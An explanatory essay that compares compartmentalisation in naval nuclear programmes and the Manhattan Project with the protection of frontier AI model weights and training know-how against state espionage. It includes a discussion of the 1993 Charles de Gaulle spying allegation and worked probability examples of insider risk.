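# Dividing design secrets against foreign intelligence: naval nuclear secrecy and the protection of frontier AI model weights

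## Reactor designs, model weights and the states that want them

Compartmentalisation means dividing secret information so that each person learns only the part their job requires. Navies use it when they build nuclear-powered warships, which are far too large a project for a small trusted group. In the United States, six shipyards with about 70,000 employees build and maintain these ships, according to the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025), the joint Navy and Department of Energy organisation that runs the country's naval reactors. Two laboratories with nearly 8,000 staff in total develop the reactors. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their time, also hold design secrets that foreign governments may want and that many people need to work with. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues,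 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, puts compartmentalisation at the centre of its account of how these companies could protect what they know.

### What a naval reactor is and why its design is worth stealing

A naval reactor is a compact nuclear power plant inside a ship's hull. Uranium atoms split in its core and give off heat. In the pressurised-water design that the US Navy uses, pumps drive water past the core in a sealed loop, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This hot water boils water in a separate loop, and the steam turns the turbines that drive the propellers and generate electricity. Because no step needs air, a submarine can stay submerged for about as long as its food lasts.

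The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (1995), reviewing its own secrecy rules, recounted that it had long ago released the drawings, specifications and operating instructions of Shippingport, the first civil nuclear power station. The programme protects what a warship needs and a power station does not. A warship's reactor has to work with people right next to it, keep going under battle conditions and allow repair at sea, and in a submarine the whole plant must also be small. The areas that officials keep classified under the Department of Energy's *10 C.F.R. Subpart B*, a federal rule on nuclear secrets, include features of naval reactors "not common to or required for civilian power reactors". The programme's classification guide covered more than 600 topics in 1995, most of them technical.

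Shielding is the dense material around the reactor that absorbs its radiation before it reaches the crew. Each US naval plant carries over 100 tons of lead, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Nuclear Propulsion*. Aircraft carriers have space for offices and equipment beside the reactor compartments. The sides needed shielding so that people could work there without a time limit, according to a history from the Idaho National Laboratory, where the Navy tested its prototype carrier reactor. Shielding takes up weight and space that a ship could use for something else. A navy that learned how a rival protects its crews with less material could build a smaller ship or fit more into the same one.

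Core life is the time a reactor runs before it needs new fuel. The first US submarine core lasted about 62,000 miles, and current cores last more than a million. The Navy designed the reactor of its Virginia-class attack submarines to run for the ship's whole planned life of 33 years, and the coming Columbia class should exceed 40. The French carrier Charles de Gaulle, the subject of an unproven allegation of British spying in 1993, can sail for five years at 25 knots before refuelling, according to Naval Technology. The practical difference is large, although the US figures are planned service lives and the French one assumes continuous steaming at a set speed. The carrier's first refuelling refit lasted from September 2007 to December 2008, though the yard also did other work in that time.

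A submarine's propulsion plant must also be quiet, because navies find submarines largely by listening for them. Pumps and turbines make noise, so the US programme limits the sound its components may radiate. The 1995 review gives the Falklands War of 1982 as an example of what an undetected submarine can do. After a British nuclear submarine sank the cruiser General Belgrano, the Argentine fleet did not leave port again to join the fighting. *Preserving America’s Undersea Advantage in the Indo-Pacific* (Seif, 2026), by the commander of US submarine forces, describes stealth and persistence under the sea as strengths that others find hard to replicate.

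The US Navy's intelligence chief, Brookes (2026), expects China's next two classes of nuclear submarine to enter service from the late 2020s through the 2030s, with substantial advances in reactor design and quieting. The source of these advances is less clear. The Washington Times (2024) quoted Admiral Sam Paparo, the US commander in the Indo-Pacific, as expecting Russia to give China submarine technology. Vasily Kashin, a Moscow scholar of the Chinese military, told the Taipei Times (2023) that Chinese engineers might have adapted Russian designs and drawn on other sources, including espionage. Both are informed judgements, but neither shows that China has stolen a design.

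A state that stole the design of a US naval reactor would still have to build it. The heavy components of a US plant take four to eight years of machining, welding, heat treatment and testing. The theft would save the state the decades of trial and error that went into the design.

### What an AI laboratory has to protect

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers in it. The weights are useless before training. In training, the developer's computers run the model over an enormous body of text and other data and adjust the weights a little at a time until the model's output improves. The finished weights are stored as a file. RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and expected it to grow.

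That file holds the result of nearly everything the developer spent. RAND cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Someone who copies the weights pays none of this and needs only enough computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. RAND priced the computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The copy then runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

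Training know-how is the knowledge a developer uses to produce a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call its core "algorithmic insights", which they define as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. Some concern the training run itself, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training, or make a finished model cheaper and faster to run. For language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months.

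The two kinds of secret differ first in where they are. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers. Know-how is spread over code, documents, chat messages, whiteboards and people's memories. Size matters too, and it works against the defender. Copying terabytes takes time and leaves traces, whereas some of the most valuable methods fit into a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. (Not all know-how is so compact. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code.)

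Stolen weights give the thief one working model. Stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to train models. RAND's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers to make it more useful. A rival who had obtained the method before its publication would have had an advantage in each model it trained afterwards.

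*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, is public evidence of foreign demand for American AI. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The agencies name six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, which they say drew billions of tokens from American frontier models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies did this by sending requests to the models, often through intermediaries that hid who was asking, rather than by stealing weights or internal documents. Government awareness does not establish that the government directed the campaigns. The agencies also conclude that the companies shortened their development times and cut their costs considerably, which suggests a motive.

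### Clearances, compartments and insiders

The vocabulary for dividing secrets comes mostly from government. A clearance is an official finding that a government may trust a person with secrets up to a given level. Need-to-know is the rule that even a cleared person gets only the information the job requires. A compartment is a defined body of information open only to the people on its access list. An integrator is someone whose job requires knowledge from several or all compartments, such as an engineer who makes the reactor, its shielding and the hull fit together. An insider is someone with legitimate access who passes secrets on by choice, under pressure or through carelessness.

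In American nuclear work, clearances give access to a legal category of information called Restricted Data. It covers nuclear weapons, the production of the uranium and plutonium that go into them, and the use of such material to produce energy. The Department of Energy's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) explains that this information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody marks it, until an official releases it. Jonathan Toebbe, a naval reactor engineer later sentenced for espionage-related offences, had a clearance that gave him access to Restricted Data. According to the Justice Department, the information he could see included design elements, operating parameters and performance characteristics of warship reactors.

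Secrecy rules can also cover facts that look harmless individually. Before the 1995 review of naval reactor secrets, an intelligence analyst briefed the reviewers on how a knowledgeable person can assemble seemingly minor details into a very accurate picture of classified technology. US rules therefore allow officials to classify a compilation even when every item in it is public.

### RAND's five attackers and five levels

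How much protection a secret needs depends on who is trying to steal it. RAND's 2024 report sorted attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, a set of measures that RAND and the experts it consulted judged sufficient against that class.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who mounts such operations | Matching level |
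|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
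| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public methods | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities | SL5 |

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence service can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while only a handful of targets justify an OC5 operation. Attackers at OC4 and above also have advantages that are hard to buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

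Insiders do not quite fit this scheme. A disgruntled researcher has access but not ten colleagues or a million dollars, and RAND places such people in OC3 because defending robustly against them takes a comparable investment. An employee planted by a foreign state is a harder case, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address at level 4.

RAND is less confident about the higher security levels. It says an SL3 system "can likely thwart" criminal syndicates and insiders, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the strongest states. These assessments rest on expert judgement (32 interviews for the 2024 report, 20 participants for the 2026 one) and on known past attacks, because nobody has run a controlled test of a laboratory against a billion-dollar espionage campaign.

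The original levels apply to weights. The 2026 report adds a scale for training know-how, the insight security levels ISL1 to ISL5, which cover the same five attackers but call for partly different measures. A company could reasonably be at different levels on the two scales, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how.

The leading American laboratories appear to fall short of the security levels meant to stop state attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 for protecting weights. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing both below level 3. On either account, their defences could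 not reliably stop a determined intelligence service.

### The argument from naval practice

If AI laboratories need protection against states, it makes sense to look at organisations that have long defended themselves against states.

1. Navies kept design secrets from strong intelligence services by limiting what each person knew.
2. The secrets of AI laboratories are alike in the respects that matter.
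3. Therefore laboratories should divide knowledge in the same way.

The first premise contains two historical claims. It holds that the secrets stayed secret, and that the reason was the division of knowledge rather than vetting, guards, or the difficulty of building a naval reactor even with the drawings.

The Department of Energy's 1997 review offers one way to make the comparison in the second premise precise. It sorts information by how well secrecy can protect it. Human decisions, such as a shipping date, are the safest, because an adversary cannot work them out independently. Scientific facts are the least safe, because any skilled investigator may discover them. Technical methods fall in between, because a rival may search for years without finding one or may reach the same goal cheaply by another route. Shielding designs and training methods both seem to be technical methods in this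 sense, which is some reason to think the premise plausible. Model weights fit the scheme less neatly, because a competitor will not arrive at the same numbers but may, with enough computing power, data and skill, train a model that does the same work.

Some people who study AI security already support this conclusion. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation "the central organizing principle for insight security", and the experts they consulted strongly agreed that it was important. But they are writing about know-how, and they describe compartmentalisation as the largest departure from how one protects weights. Their report sets out what it would take to keep a given secret from a given attacker, and leaves each company to decide whether the secret is worth the cost.

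## The 1993 spying allegation at the Charles de Gaulle shipyard

Compartmentalisation limits what each worker knows, but a shipyard also has to let in inspectors, who need to look at other people's work. In August 1993 The Guardian reported that British intelligence officers had used this access to study the French carrier Charles de Gaulle, then under construction at Brest. The British government and the French security service denied it, and the story remains unproven.

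### What The Guardian reported and who denied it

The first article, by Paul Webster and Richard Norton-Taylor, appeared on the front page on 23 August 1993 under the headline "French Foil MI6 Carrier Snoop". It alleged that a group of engineers inspecting the ship were officers of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, apparently there to learn how the builders shielded the nuclear reactors, among other technical details. On 24 August the paper printed a second article on page 3, "MI6 Carrier Affair Denied", in which the British government and the Direction de la surveillance du territoire (DST), then the French counter-espionage service, denied that there had been any incident.

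The shipbuilder, the French state naval construction organisation, also rejected claims that foreigners, "including Britons", had been caught spying on the carrier. Nundy reported this in *Spy denial*, a one-sentence item in the Independent whose online copy has no date. The wording suggests that the rumours also covered other nationalities. A journalist's one-sentence paraphrase is too little to establish whether the organisation was denying that there were any spies or only that any had been caught.

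Searches of open archives have not found the full text of either Guardian article or any French newspaper report of the affair. The surviving summaries leave out how many engineers there were, whom they claimed to work for, how long they stayed and who told The Guardian.

The British denial is weak evidence because a government that had sent the officers would also have had good reason to deny it. To use invented numbers, if the British government would deny a true story 95 times in 100 and a false one 99 times in 100, someone who had put the story's probability at 50 per cent would lower that to about 49 per cent after the denial.

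The DST's denial probably counts for a little more. A counter-espionage service that catches foreign officers has a success to report, and France sometimes acted against foreign spies. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the French Expelled Those Five Americans* describes how French counter-intelligence caught Americans paying French officials for commercial information, and the government sent the agents home in 1995. But in the summer of 1993, the French government had good reason to avoid another spy story.

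### Allies accusing allies

That spring American newspapers had published extracts from a secret French list of targets. Doyle (1993), in *French spies shop for trade secrets*, described it as a 21-page document from 1990. The Independent obtained it from a US congressman, who had it from the CIA. One of its top priorities was the V-22 Osprey, an experimental American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. French agents were also to find out what its maker, Bell Textron, planned to do with the British helicopter company Westland. According to Doyle's *Business spy war erupts between US and France*, the list contained 49 high-technology companies and 24 financial firms. France had also just recalled two officials whom the FBI had caught trying to steal information on the Osprey. Hughes Aircraft pulled out of the Paris Air Show, partly because of the list. French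 officials called the document old news and pointed to a January 1990 agreement in which the French and American services promised to stop spying on each other.

The quarrel also reached the British parliament, where the MP Llew Smith asked on 9 June what the defence secretary had said to his French counterpart about French spying on British defence manufacturers. The reply in Hansard (1993), the official record, only refers him to an answer the prime minister had given two days earlier.

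Gerard Burke, a former senior official of the US National Security Agency, told Doyle that, as far as he knew, Britain was also one of about 20 countries engaged in economic espionage. An unnamed former head of a European intelligence service ranked Germany, Britain and Sweden as the most effective, partly because their agents were seldom caught. Neither man cited a British operation.

A case from two years earlier closely resembles the Brest story, with the roles changed. In the spring of 1991, US agents followed six Frenchmen across the United States, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *French Riled by US Claims Of Industrial Espionage*. The men presented themselves as engineers looking for better ways to protect nuclear installations, but US officials believed they wanted information on stealth aircraft. France denied any involvement. The report appeared in May 1993, three months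 before The Guardian's article. The case makes the alleged method more believable, since American officials thought a friendly service had used a similar one. But the idea of spies disguised as nuclear engineers was also already circulating, so people would have readily believed a rumour about Brest.

There is stronger evidence that allies spied on French nuclear work in general. Richelson (2006), in *U.S. Intelligence and the French Nuclear Weapons Program*, published documents showing that American intelligence had targeted the programme as early as 1946. The CIA ran human sources, the National Security Agency intercepted communications, and spy planes and satellites photographed reactors and test sites (National Security Archive, 2006). These operations concerned weapons, and the spying ally was the United States, but they make it hard to dismiss the Brest story on the ground that allies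 would not spy on France.

### Why Britain might have wanted to look

By 1993, Britain had run nuclear submarines for three decades and already knew how to shield a reactor. It might still have wanted to compare French designs with its own, because two navies that solve the same problem separately will make different choices.

The type of reactor may have been another motive. The Charles de Gaulle has two K15 pressurised-water reactors, each producing 150 megawatts of heat. Réseau (1994), a Breton science magazine, reported that they were of the same type as those of Le Triomphant, a nuclear missile submarine then under construction at Cherbourg. Someone who studied the carrier, presumably at a less closely guarded site than Cherbourg, would therefore have learned something about the propulsion of France's nuclear deterrent.

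Neither motive is very strong. Britain had no nuclear-powered surface ships and later chose conventional engines for its own large carriers. Discovery would also have given France a ready answer to complaints about its own spying. But intelligence services do not always weigh motive and risk sensibly. Vincent Cannistraro, a retired CIA official, told Doyle that the two Frenchmen caught over the Osprey could have got their information legitimately. The lack of a good motive is therefore only weak evidence against the allegation.

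### A ship is easiest to study before it is finished

France ordered the carrier in February 1986. The Brest yard laid down the hull on 14 April 1989 and floated it on 7 May 1994. Money ran short, and work stopped four times, in 1990, 1991, 1993 and 1995, which kept the unfinished nuclear warship in the dockyard longer. The ship entered service on 18 May 2001, five years late.

On a finished ship, the reactor sits behind closed, guarded doors, and radiation keeps people out of its compartment while it runs. During construction, the compartment is open. Fitters need drawings close at hand, and workers install the shield in stages, so anyone present can see the inner layers before later ones cover them.

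Réseau put the workforce on the carrier at 1,000 to 1,200, depending on the period, and two-thirds of them worked for private firms inside the naval dockyard. Three-quarters of the yard's 6.3 billion franc budget went on orders to private industry. In the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 10278*, the deputy Jean-Yves Cozan asked what the defence minister was doing to steer subcontracts to firms in Finistère and the rest of Brittany. Each new subcontractor brought more people with a valid reason to be on site. Even foreign inspectors could have a valid reason. In 2025 a British exchange officer openly oversaw the inspection and cleaning of the same carrier's hull, according to the Royal Navy's *Anglo-French naval link-up could lead to revolution in cleaning warships* (2025).

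Concern about spying in Brest predated the 1993 allegation reported in The Guardian. The Harvard Crimson's 1986 article *French Expel Four Soviet Diplomats* reports that the city's mayor suspended a friendship agreement with Tallinn, in Soviet Estonia, in 1983 because he thought Brest was becoming a key point for Soviet spying.

The project divided its knowledge to some extent. Technicatome was responsible for the reactors, a state establishment at Indret, near Nantes, for the propulsion machinery, and an engineering office based mainly in Paris for the combat system. The Brest yard built the ship and integrated these systems, so a visitor there could see how the parts fit together rather than just one part, such as the turbines at Indret.

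The reactors were probably not yet in the ship at the time of the allegation. In January 1994 Réseau still used the future tense to describe their position in the ship. In May 1994 Info DGA (1994), the magazine of the French defence procurement agency, reported that Indret was finishing the assembly of the two reactor plants. The yard installed the first reduction gear, an 82-tonne unit that carries power from the turbines to the propeller shaft, on 24 September 1993, a month after the allegation. An inspector that summer would most likely have found empty reactor spaces, any shielding already built into the structure, and drawings, which would have been more valuable than a look at the ship itself.

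### What an inspector can learn from a shield

Engineers often describe shielding in tenth-value layers. One tenth-value layer is the thickness of a material that lets through a tenth of the radiation of a given kind and energy. Because each layer cuts what the one before it let through, two layers pass a hundredth and three pass a thousandth. For a wall of thickness *x* and a material whose tenth-value layer is *T*, the rule is:

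fraction passing = 10^(−*x*/*T*)

Suppose an inspector judges a wall to be 15 centimetres thick and believes its material has a tenth-value layer of 5 centimetres. The inspector would conclude that the wall is three layers thick and lets through a thousandth of the radiation. But a less effective material may look the same under a coat of paint. If the wall is made of one with a tenth-value layer of 7.5 centimetres, it is only two layers thick and lets through a hundredth of the radiation, ten times as much.

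Knowing the fraction of radiation that passes through the wall is not enough to calculate the dose on the crew's side, which also depends on how much radiation reaches the inner face. But if the designers aimed to just meet a published dose limit for the crew, a knowledgeable visitor could use the wall's thickness and material to estimate the radiation on the reactor's side, which would be a clue to the reactor's design.

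A real shield is also more complicated than the rule. A reactor gives off gamma rays and neutrons. Dense materials such as lead stop gamma rays well, while hydrogen-rich materials such as water and some plastics slow neutrons. When the shield absorbs neutrons it can give off new gamma rays, so the order of the layers matters. Radiation also leaks along the openings for pipes and cables. Someone who saw the wall half built might note the order of the layers and the path of the pipes, but would need a sample or a specification to be sure of the materials. They still wouldn't know why the designers chose that arrangement, which a navy would have to know before it could safely make its own shield thinner.

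The thickness may also have changed after 1993, so an inspector's figure from that year could well have been out of date by 2001. Moxon reported in Flight International, shortly before the carrier entered service, that the navy had to add protection all around the reactor after international radiation recommendations became stricter. This cost a billion francs, about a twentieth of the programme's total price. By the rule above, halving the permitted dose takes only 0.3 of a tenth-value layer more, or 1.5 centimetres in the example, so the expense presumably came from adding material all round a ship that the yard had largely built.

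Some of what a visitor could have measured soon became public anyway. Réseau reported that the technical details of the reactors were secret, but on the same page it gave the size and position of their steel containment vessels, which were cylinders ten metres high and ten metres wide, amidships, just below the aircraft hangar. The French authorities evidently did not think the outer dimensions needed to be secret.

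### How much the allegation can support

The allegation draws attention to how a spy could have reached the secret by entering the yard as a visitor with a legitimate reason to be there, while spaces were open and drawings were out. The way the yard worked is evidence that this route existed, even if The Guardian's story was entirely wrong. Inspectors make good cover because people expect them to ask questions. Other organisations that admit inspectors face a similar risk, including AI laboratories that give outside evaluators access to their models.

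A denied newspaper report, with no names, documents or prosecution to support it, cannot establish whether MI6 took this route. It also cannot show how often such spying happens, because spies who complete an inspection unnoticed go unreported, and nobody has counted the honest inspections.

In its first headline, the Guardian also credited the French with foiling the attempt. If that was right, the affair was at least partly a success for French security, but it would still be unclear how much the visitors had learned before anyone stopped them.

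## How dividing knowledge limits a loss

An inspector at Brest could have learned a lot because so many parts of the ship came together in one place. Compartmentalisation reduces how much any one person can give away, though it would not have kept the inspector out and does not make anyone more loyal. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, set the pattern for later secret government programmes in its compartmentalisation and in other respects, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

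### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted people to have the information their jobs required "and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official US history, quotes this need-to-know rule and describes how his organisation, the Manhattan District, applied it. Managers were to divide employees into small teams, and no team could inspect or discuss another's work.

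The District divided drawings and orders as well as people. It broke up the blueprints of the production plants so that someone holding a few sheets would learn little about the whole. Firms that took equipment orders had to make an item in one place and assemble it in another. When the plants started up, managers spread orders for raw materials over several suppliers so that none could easily work out what the materials were for.

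The largest compartments were sites far apart from each other. Workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, those at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, and scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. Nobody could travel between the sites without Groves's permission, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014).

Still, the sites needed each other's results. In June 1943 Groves met Arthur Compton, director of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of Los Alamos, to settle what the two laboratories could share. The laboratories would exchange only data that helped the work at both. The agreement named the people who could take part and ruled out any exchange about production reactors, weapons or schedules. Information on the most sensitive matters could be exchanged only when Oppenheimer or one designated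 group leader visited Chicago. Anyone who needed something the agreement did not cover had to ask Groves or his district engineer.

### Trusted people who were not told

The best-known case of divided knowledge is the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge. Its 1,152 calutrons separated uranium-235, which a bomb needs, from the heavier and far more common uranium-238. About 10,000 young women operated them, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. They watched meters and adjusted knobs to keep the output high. According to a history of the plant published by the Department of Energy, they thought they were making "some sort of catalyst" for the war. Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, recalled in the Tennessee Encyclopedia that she had no idea what the work was. She and her colleagues found out on 6 August 1945, when Hiroshima was bombed.

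An operator could have told a spy what the control panels looked like, what the meters usually read and roughly how many machines there were, and a physicist might have learned something from that. But the operator could not have known which details mattered. The false explanation she was given for her work probably protected the secret better than silence would have, because people who believe they know what they are making have less reason to guess.

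The calutron operators knew part of the secret but not its purpose. At Los Alamos, everyone needed a clearance, including the officers who ran the military post around the laboratory, but most of those officers did not know what the scientists were doing because they did not need to know it to run the post. Groves applied the same principle to senior people, and gave no one access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

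Beyond dividing a secret, officials can hide that it exists. People who do not know there is a secret cannot ask about it or let it slip. The operators at Oak Ridge knew their work was secret, but most members of Congress did not know the project existed. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*, traces this practice to President Roosevelt's demand for "absolute secrecy" in March 1942, which officials came to read as an order to conceal the project's existence. In a 1965 interview held by the Nuclear Museum, Groves said that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman had known nothing of the project until he became President.

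That is hard to keep up for a project with whole towns of its own. As a senator, Truman had already tried to audit the Manhattan Project after hearing about some of its big production sites. Asking editors to avoid terms such as "atomic energy" also showed them what the government was interested in, so officials added decoys such as "yttrium" to the list. In his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves wrote that he agreed to the list very reluctantly but later thought it had been essential (passage reprinted by the blog Isegoria in *Piecing together of bits of published information*, 2025).

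The Soviet bomb programme also had compartments, and one of them held the stolen American secrets. Wellerstein described it in a 2013 interview for the oral history collection Voices of the Manhattan Project. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the programme, had his spies' reports rewritten as the work of an unknown Soviet laboratory and asked his scientists for their opinion. Only one or two of the scientists knew that the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos, and the others could test the reports' contents without finding out.

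### The exception at Los Alamos

Designing a bomb was harder to divide than running a calutron, because nobody could say in advance which result would matter to whom. In March 1943 Oppenheimer invited the physicist Enrico Fermi to a three-week conference at Los Alamos. He wrote in *Oppenheimer's Invitation to Fermi* that information had been "so highly compartmentalized" that the scientists would gain from a long and thorough discussion.

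By June he had set out rules for the laboratory, which the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* summarises. People could read a document if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could give someone access to specific information, and division leaders could recommend general access. There were no rules for conversation, but Oppenheimer urged everyone to think before speaking. The laboratory also held a technical colloquium, which soon became weekly. Groves complained that it involved too much discussion of the project as a whole, and Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale. They agreed that scientists could attend but technicians could not. Groves still forbade discussion of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, or of production schedules, though the laboratory badly needed the schedules.

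A scientist who went to the colloquium every week would have had a fairly complete and accurate picture of the laboratory's problems and progress. Speakers sometimes left out the numbers, which made a talk less useful to a spy, but leaving out essential science would have defeated the purpose of meeting. Los Alamos was therefore one large compartment for weapon design, closed to the outside and fairly open to the scientists within it. Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass all spied for the Soviet Union there. Their spying shows that the openness put design secrets at risk, but the colloquium was not necessarily a mistake, since stricter division might have delayed the bomb.

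### A worked example

Some invented numbers make the effect of division easier to see. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 people, and over some period a foreign service has a 0.2 per cent chance of recruiting each of them, independently of the others. If *p* is the chance for one person, then for a group of *n* people:

chance of at least one spy = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the whole organisation, the chance is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86.5 per cent. If everyone knows every secret, that is also the chance that the organisation loses them all.

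Now suppose management divides the secret into ten equal compartments of 100 people each. The chance of at least one spy is still 86.5 per cent, but a spy can now give away only one compartment. The chance of losing a given compartment is 1 − 0.998^100, or 18.1 per cent, so the organisation loses 1.8 of the ten on average. It loses all ten only if every compartment contains a spy, which has a probability of 0.181^10, or about 4 in 100 million.

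But someone has to make the parts work together, so the last row of the table adds ten integrators who know the contents of every compartment. Each has the same 0.2 per cent chance of being recruited.

| Arrangement | At least one spy | Average loss, out of ten compartments | Everything lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people who all know everything | 86.5% | 8.6 | 86.5% |
| Ten compartments of 100 | 86.5% | 1.8 | about 4 in 100 million |
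| Ten compartments of 100, plus ten integrators | 86.8% | 2.0 | 2.0% |

The integrators hardly change the average loss, but they make total loss about 500,000 times more likely. Nearly all of the 2 per cent chance of total loss comes from the chance that one of them is a spy. As long as the numbers are small, each further integrator adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of total loss. An organisation that mainly fears losing everything therefore gains much more by removing one integrator than by adding an eleventh compartment.

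A figure of 0.2 per cent is close to the share of major spies at Los Alamos. Wellerstein counted at least three there in his interview, and the employment graph reproduced in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013) shows a couple of thousand employees at most, which gives about 0.15 per cent. The share for the whole project seems to be much lower. Counterintelligence agents handled about 100 suspected espionage cases, and Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the bomb up to August 1945, which gives 0.02 per cent.

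Both estimates are uncertain, because more people passed through Los Alamos than worked there at any one time, some of the suspects were presumably innocent, and nobody can count the spies who were never found. Officials at the time certainly missed some. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the project's internal history, written in 1944, whose writers believed that prompt action had kept any substantial information from getting out. Still, judging by these figures, 0.2 per cent seems about right for a very attractive target and too high for a large workforce in general.

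### How few integrators a project can have

The Nuclear Museum describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project. With a single integrator, the chance of total loss in the example would be 0.2 per cent. The real project probably had more than one. In December 1942 Compton suggested increasing the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", which implies that there were some already. He worried that scientists were not exchanging enough data to solve their problems on time.

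People who connect only two compartments are partial integrators, and dividing work into smaller compartments requires more of these people. Ten compartments form 45 possible pairs, and twenty form 190. People in most of these pairs may never need to talk to each other, but an organisation that keeps dividing its work will at some point give people more access to other compartments to keep the work going. The Chicago agreement limited this access by naming the people who could talk and restricting the subjects they could discuss.

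An organisation can also watch its integrators more closely than everyone else. Counterintelligence men accompanied Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence almost continuously. They served as bodyguards, but Boris Pash, the officer who investigated Oppenheimer, had recommended that Oppenheimer's guards also keep watch on him. If such scrutiny lowered each integrator's chance of recruitment to 0.05 per cent, the chance of total loss in the example would fall from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

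A project chooses its integrators because it cannot do without them, so there is no reason to assume they will be safer than average. Pash reported in June 1943 that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". Groves had him cleared within weeks, regardless of what was in the file, because he was "absolutely essential to the project". Oppenheimer is not among the project's known spies, so Groves may well have judged him correctly. But Groves did not have many equally able candidates who worried his security officers less.

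### Recruiters choose their targets

The example assumes that recruitment is random, which understates the risk. A foreign service that knows who the integrators are will concentrate on them. If its efforts raise the chance of recruiting each of the ten from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the chance of total loss rises to 18.3 per cent. The service first has to find out who they are, which is a good reason to keep the access lists secret too. Soviet intelligence chose its targets on the Manhattan Project. It sent a highly trained engineer to Chicago to find sources at the Metallurgical Laboratory, and by April 1944 he had obtained considerable technical information from employees there.

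Recruits are often not independent either. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, several employees passed information to Communist Party members, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. People who share a cause or a friend may be recruited together even if they work in different compartments. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that a service finds a network running through the whole organisation, and that everyone's chance of recruitment then rises to 2 per cent. Even without integrators, the chance of losing all ten compartments would be about 1 in 400. The table's figure of 4 in 100 million is not a forecast, because it depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

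### Putting fragments together

An analyst who receives three of the ten compartments may be able to work out much of the rest, so the loss could be greater than the three tenths counted in the example. If any five compartments are enough to reconstruct the whole, the chance of total loss without integrators is 2.2 per cent, about the same as the chance the ten integrators cause. It rises to 9 per cent if four are enough and 27 per cent if three are enough. How the organisation draws the boundaries therefore matters, because ten compartments that each reveal the general approach give much less protection than ten that make little sense separately.

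Groves worried a great deal that an enemy could reconstruct the project from dropped phrases, names and places, and he wrote in his memoir that published scraps of information were a prime source for every intelligence organisation. His agents therefore investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leakage, most of which seem to have been accidental. In 1943 they looked into several Protestant clergymen in the South whose sermons mentioned the devastating energy in uranium-235. They traced the references to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

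Some outsiders did put pieces together. Wellerstein told the radio station WQXR that John Raper of the Cleveland Press gathered rumours in Santa Fe and, in March 1944, published an account of a forbidden city of scientists near Los Alamos. In early 1945 seven visiting Indian scientists asked to tour the uranium plant in Tennessee. When security officers looked for the leak, the scientists said they had deduced what was going on, as any technical person might have. A national magazine ran an article that hinted at implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing the plutonium with explosives. Groves's investigators traced this to an inquisitive reporter in another country.

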